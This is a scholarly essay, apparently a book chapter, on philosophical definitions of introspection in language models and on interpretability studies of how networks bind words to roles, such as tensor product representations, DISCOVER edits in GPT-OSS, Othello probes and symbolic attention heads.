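Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This excludes mere imitation, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro's statement, when asked how it had written a poem about elephants, that it had read the poem aloud several times. But the definition allows the causal process to run through the model's own output, so a model can introspect on how randomly it is choosing words by judging the style of a sentence it has just written.

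Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a state can cause a correct report of itself without introspection. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this wouldn't ordinarily count as introspection. They define introspection as a process that reveals a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge could, using the same amount of computation or less.

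The reference to computation matters because, without intervention, a network's weights and input determine all its activations. Anyone who has both can run the model and read every activation, so privileged access has to mean an advantage over a particular observer rather than access to facts hidden from everyone else. A model can never have this advantage over an observer who may run an exact copy of it with the same amount of computation, but it can easily have it over one who sees only the text.

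Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its state to demonstrate introspective awareness:

1. **Accuracy:** the description is true.
2. **Grounding:** it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality:** the influence does not pass through the model's own earlier outputs.
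4. **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

An example shows why the fourth condition is necessary. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", as expected given the question, and the stimulation then makes "love" the next word. The sentence meets the first three conditions, but nothing in the model registered a thought about love before the sentence was complete.

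Singh and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about a first-order state. A model can meet the first requirement without the second. If we ask which letter its answer to a question would begin with, it can work out the answer and report the letter. An outsider might struggle to predict that letter, but the model has only answered a question and spelled the result. This matters for *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which defines introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy (how it would respond to various inputs), because a model can learn a good deal about its policy just by following it.

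### Three systems put to the test

Three simple systems show how these definitions differ.

The first is a sentiment classifier, a network that labels film reviews positive or negative. We change its labels so that it prints "my internal state is positive" instead of "the review is positive", but leave the computation unchanged. The second is the length alarm. The third is a reflective program that keeps a log of every value it assigns. At regular intervals it obtains a description of its memory and compares this with the log. If the log shows that it last set x to 3 but x is now 7, it prints "my state was altered" and changes x back to 3.

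| Definition | Relabeled classifier | Length alarm | Reflective program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Passes | Passes when it is right | Passes when it is right |
| Song and colleagues | Passes if outsiders with the same resources predict its state less well | Passes against an observer who sees only the text | Passes against an observer who sees only the output |
| Lindsey | Fails the fourth condition | Meets the first three when it is right; nothing indicates the fourth | Passes when it is right |
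| Singh and colleagues | Fails on second-order computation | Gives no evidence of second-order computation | Passes, since it uses descriptions of its state to correct it |

The classifier shows that privileged access can amount to very little. Suppose it mistakes a sarcastic review for praise. Its report "my internal state is positive" is then true, while an outsider who understood the sarcasm would probably guess that its state was negative. The classifier has an advantage over outsiders when it misunderstands the review, and that advantage comes from a change of label. Song and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, noting that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would not intuitively be introspection and that their definition could exclude such low-level states.

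The alarm shows where Lindsey disagrees with Singh and colleagues. Lindsey acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of metacognitive representations, but he argues that the right question can provide indirect evidence. If we ask a model whether it notices an unexpected thought, a stimulated urge to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so he infers that the model must first have recognized something about its state. His question does rule out direct translation of the planted concept into words, but an alarm could still produce the "yes" through a simple response to a side effect of planting the concept.

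### How people know their own minds

The definitions correspond to rival theories of human self-knowledge. In inner-sense theories, such as David Armstrong's and William Lycan's, the mind scans its own states with something like a sense organ. David Rosenthal's higher-order-thought theory requires a thought about the state, but not a scanner. Lindsey's fourth condition and Singh and colleagues' second requirement belong with these theories because they also require one state to represent another.

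Peter Carruthers holds that we know our own thoughts largely by interpreting ourselves, with the same faculty we use to interpret other people. Comșa and Shanahan align their definition with accounts of this kind. If people work this way, a model that draws conclusions about itself from its own sentences is doing something similar to what people do.

Alex Byrne defends another alternative, on which self-knowledge is "transparent". To find out whether I believe it is raining, I look at the weather rather than my mind. A language model could do the same. Asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can work out whether Canberra is the capital and put "I believe" in front of the answer. It would then report most of its beliefs accurately without any state that monitors them.

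The transparent method fails when no question about the world corresponds to the question about oneself. For example, a model can't work out whether someone has just added a vector to its activations by considering facts about Australia. Reports of such interventions are therefore better evidence of inner monitoring than reports of beliefs. But a negative result would not rule out all self-knowledge, because a model without a dedicated capacity to inspect its hidden states might still know its beliefs in the way Byrne thinks people do. Singh and colleagues say they are criticizing only the claim that models have such a capacity.

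### What "I" refers to

A self-description must also be about the system that has it. The philosopher John Perry described in 1979 how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about him. But he only stopped to fix the sack when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". Perry called "I" an essential indexical because no other description of him would have explained the change in his behavior.

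Suppose a model reads a log of its own activations and correctly reports that someone has altered them, but nothing in the model identifies the log as its own. The report describes the model only in the way that Perry's first belief described Perry. Smith's causal connection suggests that the description would also have to affect the model itself, for example by lowering its confidence in the answer it was about to give.

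*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses Perry's point to set a condition on evidence: a first-person report is about the system that produced it only if "I" refers to that system. We should expect "I" to fail this condition in a base model, which has only learned to continue text. If a model's account of itself changes with the framing of the question, "I" may still refer to the model, but the reports can't all be evidence for one account of it.

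*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists things a model could identify with, taken from work by Chua and colleagues: the running instance, the weights, the persona, the model and its surrounding software, a lineage of models, or a collective. The choice can change whether a sentence is true. "I have 70 billion parameters" describes the weights, "I have read the file you uploaded" describes the current run, and "I try to be honest" is most naturally about the assistant character that later training produces. If an experimenter adds a vector during a conversation, "my activations were altered" is true of the run, but the weights are unchanged.

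Some evidence suggests that the character matters most. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that when a trained chat model recognizes its own writing, it is recognizing the Assistant's writing. In its experiments, none of 22 other personas could take the Assistant's place as the point of reference. The character may not even be specific to one model, since "I" often seems to mean something like "an AI assistant". Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behavior at only 0.24. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

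### The missing subject

Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that language models can't introspect because introspection takes time and so requires a subject that persists, which they lack. A novelist can write a convincing diary of self-examination for a character who doesn't exist. When a language model writes such a diary, there may not even be an author. Each turn of a conversation is a separate event, possibly run on a different machine, and the transcript is the main link between turns. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a person's survival consists only in connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting intentions, but even he required these connections to have the right kind of cause. Zakharova denies that rereading a transcript is enough.

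This objection is serious for reports about lasting beliefs or past experiences, but weaker for reports about the present. While a model writes a reply, attention gives each new position access to vectors from earlier ones, so a state at one word can influence a report twenty words later without going through the text. That is enough continuity for a report such as "my activations were altered". Similarly, people with profound amnesia can still tell us that they are in pain. Zakharova acknowledges that a subject existing only for a single pass through the network could conceivably introspect, so she offers two further arguments that do not depend on persistence.

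Introspection has a feature that the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called immunity to error through misidentification. I might mistake anxiety for hunger, but if I feel hungry in the usual way, I can't sensibly wonder whether the person who is hungry is me. A model lacks this immunity if it judges how random its word choices are from the style of its text. It could judge another model's text in the same way, so it makes sense to ask whose text it is.

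The argument works against that example, but not against every self-report. Zakharova herself cites Gareth Evans's view that immunity comes from information that could only be about oneself, such as the sense of where one's limbs are. The length alarm receives information from only one set of activations, so it has nothing to misidentify. This suggests that immunity is easy to build in and that, like privileged access, it doesn't guarantee self-description.

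Misidentification can recur when the model puts the information into words. Suppose a model is writing a play in which a robot says "my memory was altered", and an internal signal of tampering makes that line more likely. The signal is about the network, but "my" refers to the robot. One could test for this by making the same alteration while the model writes lines for several characters. If they all start complaining of tampering, the signal isn't tied to the character who is supposed to be the model.

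Zakharova's remaining argument is that lightweight definitions make introspection trivial. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behavior. A smart heating system does something similar when it monitors the temperature in every room, adjusts it and sends updates to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that temperatures are not mental states, but then introspection could differ from the heating system's monitoring only in what is monitored. This is a good reason to prefer a definition that also specifies how the monitoring works. Both Lindsey and Singh and colleagues add conditions that do this, so they accept much of Zakharova's criticism.

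### Reasons and shared causes

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises a different objection, based on Robert Brandom's view that making a claim is a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says "I believe the bridge is safe" takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles them to it. A model could track its internal states without being accountable in this way. But such accountability is required for making claims about oneself, not for representing oneself. Lindsey points out that people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect. Conversely, a model could defend its self-reports fluently even if none of them depended on its states.

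The most common objection is that models are trained on so many human self-reports that they could produce plausible ones without using any information about their own internal states. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) offer a way to answer this objection in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful, meaning they match the model's behavior, and grounded, meaning they arise from the process they describe. If a decision and the report about it share an immediate cause inside the model, that is evidence that the report is grounded.

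Atkinson and colleagues trained models to make choices for fictional characters, each with random preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data never stated these preferences, so the models couldn't have copied them from text. In models that later reported the preferences accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity score between the two sets of parts was 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models that chose well but reported badly.

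This is good evidence that not all self-reports are imitation. It is not evidence of second-order representation, because the choice and the report could both draw on a state that represents what Samsa likes. That Samsa dislikes noise is a fact about a character, just as a passage being in French is a fact about the passage. A shared cause shows that the report depends on the state that produces the choice, but not that anything in the model represents that state.

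### Whether a self-description needs parts

3-LISP's descriptions of itself are symbolic, which means they have parts, such as a variable and its value, in a definite arrangement. A much simpler state might also be about the system that has it. When an animal gets more or less reward than it expected, certain neurons signal the difference. Shea argues that this signal is partly about the animal's own expectation, because whether it is correct depends on what the animal expected as well as on what it got. On this account, the signal can be about the expectation even if it has no parts and the animal has no concept of expectation.

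A confidence level could work in the same way. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem, and some quantity inside it is high when the answer is likely to be right. The quantity might represent the reliability of the model's own calculation, or just how easy the problem looks. If it represents reliability, it should fall when the model makes a mistake on an easy problem, whereas a measure of how easy the problem looks would stay high.

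Research on animals has run into the same difficulty. In 2001, Robert Hampton reported that rhesus monkeys did better on memory tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. This looks like knowledge of their own memory, but Carruthers has argued that results of this kind don't require an animal to represent its own states. For example, a weak memory might produce a weaker urge to answer.

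A single quantity can therefore describe the system, but not in much detail. Suppose experimenters plant the concepts "bread" and "ocean" in a model that is already reading about the sea, so that only "bread" is out of place. A single alarm can signal that something is unusual, but not that it is "bread". The model could have a separate alarm for every concept, but like having a separate feature for John-as-subject, this requires a new feature for every combination. A reusable state for "unusual" that could combine with any concept would be more efficient, and it would be a symbol in the sense that its parts are bound together.

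A model's sentence doesn't show whether the model internally connects the concepts that the sentence connects. "I notice an unusual thought about bread" describes the thought about bread as unusual, but the model might get "unusual" from an anomaly signal and "bread" from a separate tendency to talk about bread. Planting several concepts at once would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a model that didn't connect "unusual" to a particular concept couldn't reliably say which one was unusual.

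## Rebuilding activations from symbol structures

Adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, so a network must also connect each word with its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and most of their work on it concerns the brain.

Adding a vector for each position doesn't help. The first sentence would become cats + subject + dogs + object and the second dogs + subject + cats + object, which is the same sum. Each position's contribution has to depend on the word that fills it, so Smolensky's tensor product representations multiply the two vectors. He calls the word a filler and its position a role.

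### A worked example

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another and arranges the results in a grid. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). The grid for cats ⊗ subject has the top row (1, 1) and the bottom row (0, 0). In the table, a slash separates each grid's top and bottom rows. The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

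| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) / (0, 0) | (0, 0) / (1, −1) | (1, 1) / (1, −1) |
| dogs chase cats | (0, 0) / (1, 1) | (1, −1) / (0, 0) | (1, −1) / (1, 1) |

The two sums differ, and we can recover the words from each. To find the subject of the first sentence, we multiply its grid by the subject vector (1, 1). The top row gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 1 − 1 = 0. Halving (2, 0) gives (1, 0), which is cats. Multiplying the same grid by the object vector gives (0, 2), and halving that gives (0, 1), which is dogs. Multiplying the second sentence's grid by the subject vector gives (0, 2), so its subject is dogs.

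This procedure, called unbinding, works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by one cancels the word bound to the other. Halving corrects for the length of the role vectors. Unbinding also works without right angles, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Every role then has an unbinding vector that gives 1 when multiplied by that role's vector and 0 when multiplied by any other. In our example, the subject's unbinding vector is (½, ½). Adding a verb role would require a third dimension for exact unbinding. If all words had the same role, the grid would contain only the sum of their vectors, and the order would be lost again.

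A network's activations are lists rather than grids, and their coordinates need not line up with anyone's choice of fillers and roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a slightly more general formula for an activation **E**:

**E** = *W*(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**

Each **f** is a filler, and each **r** is its role. The matrix *W* turns the grid into a list of the right length, stretching and rotating it as needed, and **b** is a constant vector that represents what all the inputs have in common. The sum-and-difference code for letter pairs, which stored CA as (4, 2), was a simple example of this. Its fillers were single numbers, and its roles were the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

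The formula is restrictive even when *W* can be chosen freely. Changing the subject from "cats" to "lawyers" has to shift the activation by the same vector in every sentence, whatever they are chasing. A network could easily encode sentences less regularly, so a good fit is informative.

### Replacing a network's encoding with the formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method and applied it to recurrent networks, and the newer work extends it to language models.

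The experimenter starts with a trained network and specifies which fillers and roles each input contains. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and **b** to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations, while the network stays fixed. For the test, the formula's vector replaces the network's own, and the rest of the network computes the output from it. The score, approximation accuracy, is the share of new inputs on which the whole output is still correct.

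Training adjusts the formula to match activations and does not reward correct answers. If the activations didn't vary with a word's position, recording the position would not improve the match.

The simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One part of the network compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and another part produces the output from this vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten such networks, all of which reversed every test list correctly. They then fitted the formula with several role schemes, which are ways of describing a letter's position. A scheme that counts from both ends, so that a letter might be second from the left and third from the right, reached at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks. Counting from the right worked nearly as well, but counting from the left did poorly, which makes sense because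 the output begins with the last letter.

The result also held beyond recurrent networks and reversal. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four architectures and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

Two comparisons count against the explanation that the formula fits only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. First, describing each letter's role by its two neighbors gives 729 roles instead of 21, and therefore many more adjustable numbers, but it fitted worse in every combination. Second, a scheme that gave every letter the same role failed on the three tasks that depend on input order, but fitted reasonably well when the networks had to sort letters alphabetically, which makes input order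 irrelevant.

### Periods that store sentences

Language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token at every layer, and it isn't obvious which vector should represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the period token. In the models they studied, each position draws only on earlier ones, so the period is the first position with information about the complete sentence.

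They examined seven models, from GPT-2-XL to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, at five layers each. To check that the period stores the sentence, they first trained a separate "unpacking" network to reconstruct the text from the period's vector. This network was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure.

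The unpacking networks then received the formula's vectors in place of the real ones. With the roles subject, verb and object, they reconstructed every simple sentence correctly. For lists, vectors built by counting positions from both ends worked about as well as the real ones. For complex sentences, word order fitted much better than grammatical position, even when the unpacking network had to produce a grammatical analysis rather than the sentence. The period therefore seems to store mostly a sequence of words, with little of the sentence's grammatical structure.

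For complex sentences, the unpacking networks did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, even though they had trained only on real ones. At the middle layer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy rose from 71% with the real vectors to 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a noisy form of the symbolic structure and that the formula supplies a clean version. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems.

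The experimenter gives the formula the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the model had partly lost. This may explain part of the improvement. The result is still evidence of noisy structure, since an unpacking network could hardly read the clean vectors so well if the real ones were organized differently. But it doesn't show that the model can use anything as clean as the formula.

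### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The period experiments have a more basic limitation in that separate networks, rather than the language models, read the vectors. Such a network could learn to read structure that the language model never uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in which GPT-OSS itself had to work from the formula's vectors.

They gave it six tasks:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3;
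- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises;
- predicting the output of a short Python program that manipulates lists;
- turning an active sentence into a passive one;
- putting a past-tense sentence into the present;
- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time on the logic problems, 94% on the passives and more than 96% on everything else. The experimenters left the instructions and worked examples in the prompt unchanged, but they replaced the vector of every token in the problem at all 25 layers, so the model could not use its original encoding of the problem.

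With the best role scheme, accuracy was at most about 2.4 percentage points below the model's own across all six tasks, with the largest drop in arithmetic. In that scheme, each token's vector stores the token and everything before it, and the roles come from the task, such as "second letter of the list x" or "adjective describing the object". Schemes in which a token's vector stores only that token did worse, so the model seems to combine several filler–role pairs in one vector.

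In the logic task, the task-based scheme fitted better than plain word order despite using fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956), so the number of roles doesn't explain its advantage. Its lead was small on the three language tasks, so those results don't settle whether GPT-OSS represents grammatical positions or just the order of the words. Edits to the model's vectors provide better evidence.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

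If an activation is a sum of filler–role pairs, we should be able to replace one pair with another. Suppose a model has read "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". We calculate the formula's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and subtract it, then add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The model should then behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit changes every number in the activation by a small, calculated amount and doesn't use an activation from the second sentence.

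In GPT-OSS, the experimenters had to edit many vectors at once, because every token after "clever" also stores it. They tried 31 kinds of edit with 100 examples each, and on average 90.3% of the edits had exactly the intended effect.

| Edit to the model's vectors | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
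| Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Some of these edits affect more than the edited word. When the experimenters changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, the model answered −34 instead of −14. When they moved a relative clause from a singular noun to a plural one, the verb in the clause usually changed to agree with the new noun.

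When edits were restricted to the tokens concerned, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position became much less reliable. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads information about its place in the structure across later tokens.

To separate grammar from word order, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

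- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. In the first sentence, the adjective moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object of the verb. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. If the edits only changed word order, the edit calculated for one sentence should work on the other.

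Edits worked 94–100% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. On mismatched sentences, they worked at most 7% of the time when the sentence contained a prepositional phrase, but up to 61% of the time when it contained a relative clause. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical structure in these tasks, though its representations of some structures overlap.

### Pairs that the formula has never seen

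All these results are compatible with a less interesting code, in which the model might have one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, and add up whichever vectors apply. With long enough filler and role vectors, the formula can reproduce this code by giving every filler-role pair its own slot. Edits would also work, because swapping one unrelated vector for another is as easy as swapping a product.

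To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting the formula. Suppose the fitting data include "cats" as both subject and object, but "dogs" only as an object. The formula can learn the vector for dogs from the object sentences and the vector for the subject role from sentences about cats, then multiply them to predict the network's code for dogs-as-subject. The prediction will be right only if the network builds that code from the same two vectors.

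They tested this reasoning on two artificial networks with codes they had constructed. One used tensor products, and the other used a random, unrelated vector for each letter in each position. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but on withheld pairs it worked only for the first and failed completely for the second. High approximation accuracy by itself is therefore not evidence of systematic binding, and the test with withheld pairs is the most important in the study.

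The baseline for this test is generous. If a list contains three letters in new positions, someone who has worked out the rest and places those three at random will be right one time in six. With five letters in new positions, the chance is one in 120.

For the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, accuracy with five new pairs was between 86% and 90%. The fitting included a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs, and without this penalty accuracy was zero. These figures come from the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to set the strength of the penalty, but all seven models also scored well above chance on separate examples, except at the first layer in some cases. For GPT-OSS, accuracy with two new pairs was 94% on logic and 99–100% on code and the three language tasks.

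Arithmetic was the exception, with 43% accuracy on two new pairs, compared with 50% for random placement. The edits to numbers had worked almost perfectly, so the model does represent which number is where. But there is no good evidence that a 3 in first place and a 3 in second place share a component.

### Structure in a vector and structure of a vector

If a probe can read the subject of a sentence from an activation, the vector contains structural information. That information could be a small part of what the vector holds, and it could be arranged in almost any way that the probe can decode. DISCOVER instead tries to reconstruct the whole activation from the sentence, which amounts to a hypothesis about how the vector itself is structured.

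The two approaches are closely related. If we write the grid in the worked example as a list (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), top row first, the score for "the subject is cats" is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the score for "the subject is dogs" is (*c* + *d*)/2. For "cats chase dogs", which is (1, 1, 1, −1), these scores are 1 and 0. Each score is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it is a linear probe obtained without training.

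In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used this connection to derive probes from a fitted formula. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the derived probe identified the subject of a sentence 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, a model that turns text into vectors for searching, the derived probe scored 89.6% and the trained one 99.3%. The derivation also bears on attempts to describe a model as a collection of features, because a list that includes "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate directions can be accurate and still omit the vector for "actor" that both contain.

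Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to vectors for simple sentences with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained 90–94% of the variance in three models designed to represent a sentence as a single vector, but only 64–74% in the vectors that three general language models produce at the period. They suggest that the fit is worse there because training doesn't push a language model to make the period's vector a good summary of the sentence. The formula leaves 26–36% of the variance in those vectors unexplained, so "the structure of vectors" is too strong a description for them.

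The unexplained part doesn't always matter to the task. In one of Zhang and McCoy's list-reversing networks, the formula explained 83% of the variance, yet the network still reversed every list correctly from the formula's vectors. But the unexplained part might still carry information that other tasks require.

### A shared code for the Othello board

Tensor products also help determine whether any of the Othello network's 192 board features, such as "mine on D3" and "mine on E6", share a component. Linear probes don't answer this question.

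Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that must share parameters across squares and states. It learns one vector for each of the 64 squares, one for each of the three states (mine, yours and empty), and a map from the activation to a grid **B**. The score for a state on a square is **r**ᵀ**Bf**, where **r** is the square's vector and **f** is the state's. Multiplying **B** by **r**ᵀ is the same unbinding operation as in the cats-and-dogs example, and multiplying the result by **f** compares it with the state's vector.

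The tensor product probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Most of this saving is unremarkable, because a choice among three options needs only two scores, so separate linear probes could work with 65,536 parameters. A more telling result is that accuracy fell to 85% when Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the linear probes to the size of the tensor product probe.

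The learned vectors for the squares partly reflect the layout of the board, although neither the probe nor the Othello network was told which squares are next to each other. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbors among the vectors were also its neighbors on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. Some of this could come from the statistics of Othello positions, so Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random codes for the same positions. For that probe, distance on the board explained 24% of the variance.

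They also used the probe to edit the board, and the network's moves changed accordingly, with almost no errors. But edits along the ordinary linear directions worked just as well, so this doesn't favor the shared code over 192 separate features. Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product. A next step would be to withhold some pairs, such as "mine on D3", and test whether the probe can still read them.

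### Choices made by the experimenter

Both DISCOVER and the Othello probe require the experimenter to know in advance what structure to look for. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote a parser for each task that labeled every token with its role. They did this to study how a network encodes structure without also having to discover what it encodes. But needing to know the roles in advance makes the method hard to apply to ordinary text, where nobody knows the right list of roles.

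A successful fit also doesn't identify the network's own roles. A scheme that counts positions from both ends can perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the fit doesn't have to use the extra information. Nor does a fit show that the network uses tensor products in particular, because with a suitable *W* the formula covers all the main ways researchers have proposed to bind fillers to roles. The finding is best understood as support for the whole family of methods, which bind fillers to roles by multiplication and then add the pairs. The formula also doesn't explain how the network produces these vectors, which is a question for circuit tracing.

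The choice of tasks is a more serious restriction. A short program could perform any of them perfectly, and the tests with withheld pairs mostly used sentences with a single fixed pattern. These are the kinds of tasks where we would most expect networks to use symbolic structure, but most language is only partly systematic. For example, an "old friend" may be young, and a "good knife" is good for different reasons than a "good excuse". McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same formula would work for tasks that depend on such differences in meaning.

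### How the results fit the criteria for symbols

The evidence for binding is strong, because the models distinguish sentences that contain the same words and researchers can move a word from one position to another. The withheld pairs are good evidence for reuse in every domain except arithmetic. A separate feature for every word in every position, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought would soon become unmanageable, does not explain those results.

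The edits show that later processing depends on the arrangement. Subtracting the calculated contribution of "clever" in one role and adding its contribution in another changes what the model writes, even though no group of numbers in the vector belongs to "clever" alone. This weakens the objection that a part can't cause anything if nobody has extracted it from the vector.

It is less clear whether the models can extend this processing to combinations that are new to them. The withheld pairs were new to the formula, but GPT-OSS had no doubt seen "scientist" as the subject of many sentences. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often do badly on combinations that are new to the network itself. In one earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Training might produce systematic codes for the combinations in the data without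 producing a general way to construct codes for new ones.

None of the experiments tests discreteness. In the formula, each filler is either present or absent because the experimenters set it up that way, but tensor products can just as easily represent a blend of 70% cats and 30% dogs. One test would be to move an activation gradually from "cats" to "dogs". If the model has discrete symbols, its output should stay the same for most of the way and then switch. The success of the noise-free vectors suggests that something like this might happen, but the experiment is still needed.

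McCoy and colleagues also cite the 90.3% average for edits as evidence that the models are only approximately symbolic. That figure is hard to interpret because an edit can fail either because the model departs from symbolic structure or because the experimenters chose slightly wrong roles. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether the failures follow a pattern, such as being more common for edits between words with similar vectors.

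The edited states have content, at least by the standards applied to the Othello board. After an edit, GPT-OSS responds as if the lawyer were the clever one, although its prompt contains "the clever doctor", so its state misrepresents the sentence. Every filler and role in these experiments describes the input, whether a list, a sentence, a calculation, a program or a game board, and none describes a state of the model. The results are therefore evidence about symbols but have no bearing on whether a model represents itself.

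## Tracing how models handle variables and graded quantities

A structured state is a symbol only if something in the network uses its structure. DISCOVER, the method of McCoy and colleagues, fits a formula to a network's existing activations, so it can't identify the components that produce or use them. Researchers trace circuits to find those components.

Many of them are attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. Each position also has a separate vector called a value, and the head copies more of it the better the key matches the query. A head can therefore find a position by one property and retrieve another, much as we look up a name to find a phone number.

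Researchers often use patching to test what a component does. They record the component's activation while the model processes one text, insert it while the model processes another, and see how the output changes.

### Turning tokens into variables and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models two complete examples, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and an unfinished third, "ks ixe". These examples follow an ABA pattern, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts followed ABB. The tokens were random, so the models couldn't rely on associations between them, but Llama-3.1 70B still answered correctly 95% of the time.

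Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within an example. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching token and copies its place in the example (first), not its identity. This marks the second "iac" as an A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last item of each example and predict that the next variable is also an A.
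3. In late layers, retrieval heads use the predicted A to find the A in the unfinished example, and copy its token, "ks".

The main test used a second prompt with the tokens in a different order: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks". This prompt follows ABB, so its answer is also "ks". If patching from the second prompt into the first transfers the variable, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". Neither prompt has "ixe" as its answer, so transferring an answer couldn't produce this result. The model's scores shifted towards "ixe" both when patching early layers at the last item of each example and when patching middle layers at the end of the prompt. In another test, the two prompts shared a rule and differed only in the order of the last two tokens. The effect then came from later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

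Switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the experimenters chose heads at random, or the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to reduce it as much.

These heads do not appear to be ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. A head's importance for the symbolic stage was barely correlated with its score as an ordinary induction head (0.11), but strongly correlated with its contribution to function vectors (0.86), the activations that can make a model produce antonyms without being asked.

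Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models did well and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in analogies between letter strings and between words. However, the heads that mattered for word analogies often differed from those that mattered for other tasks, so the strategy recurs across tasks more than the individual components do.

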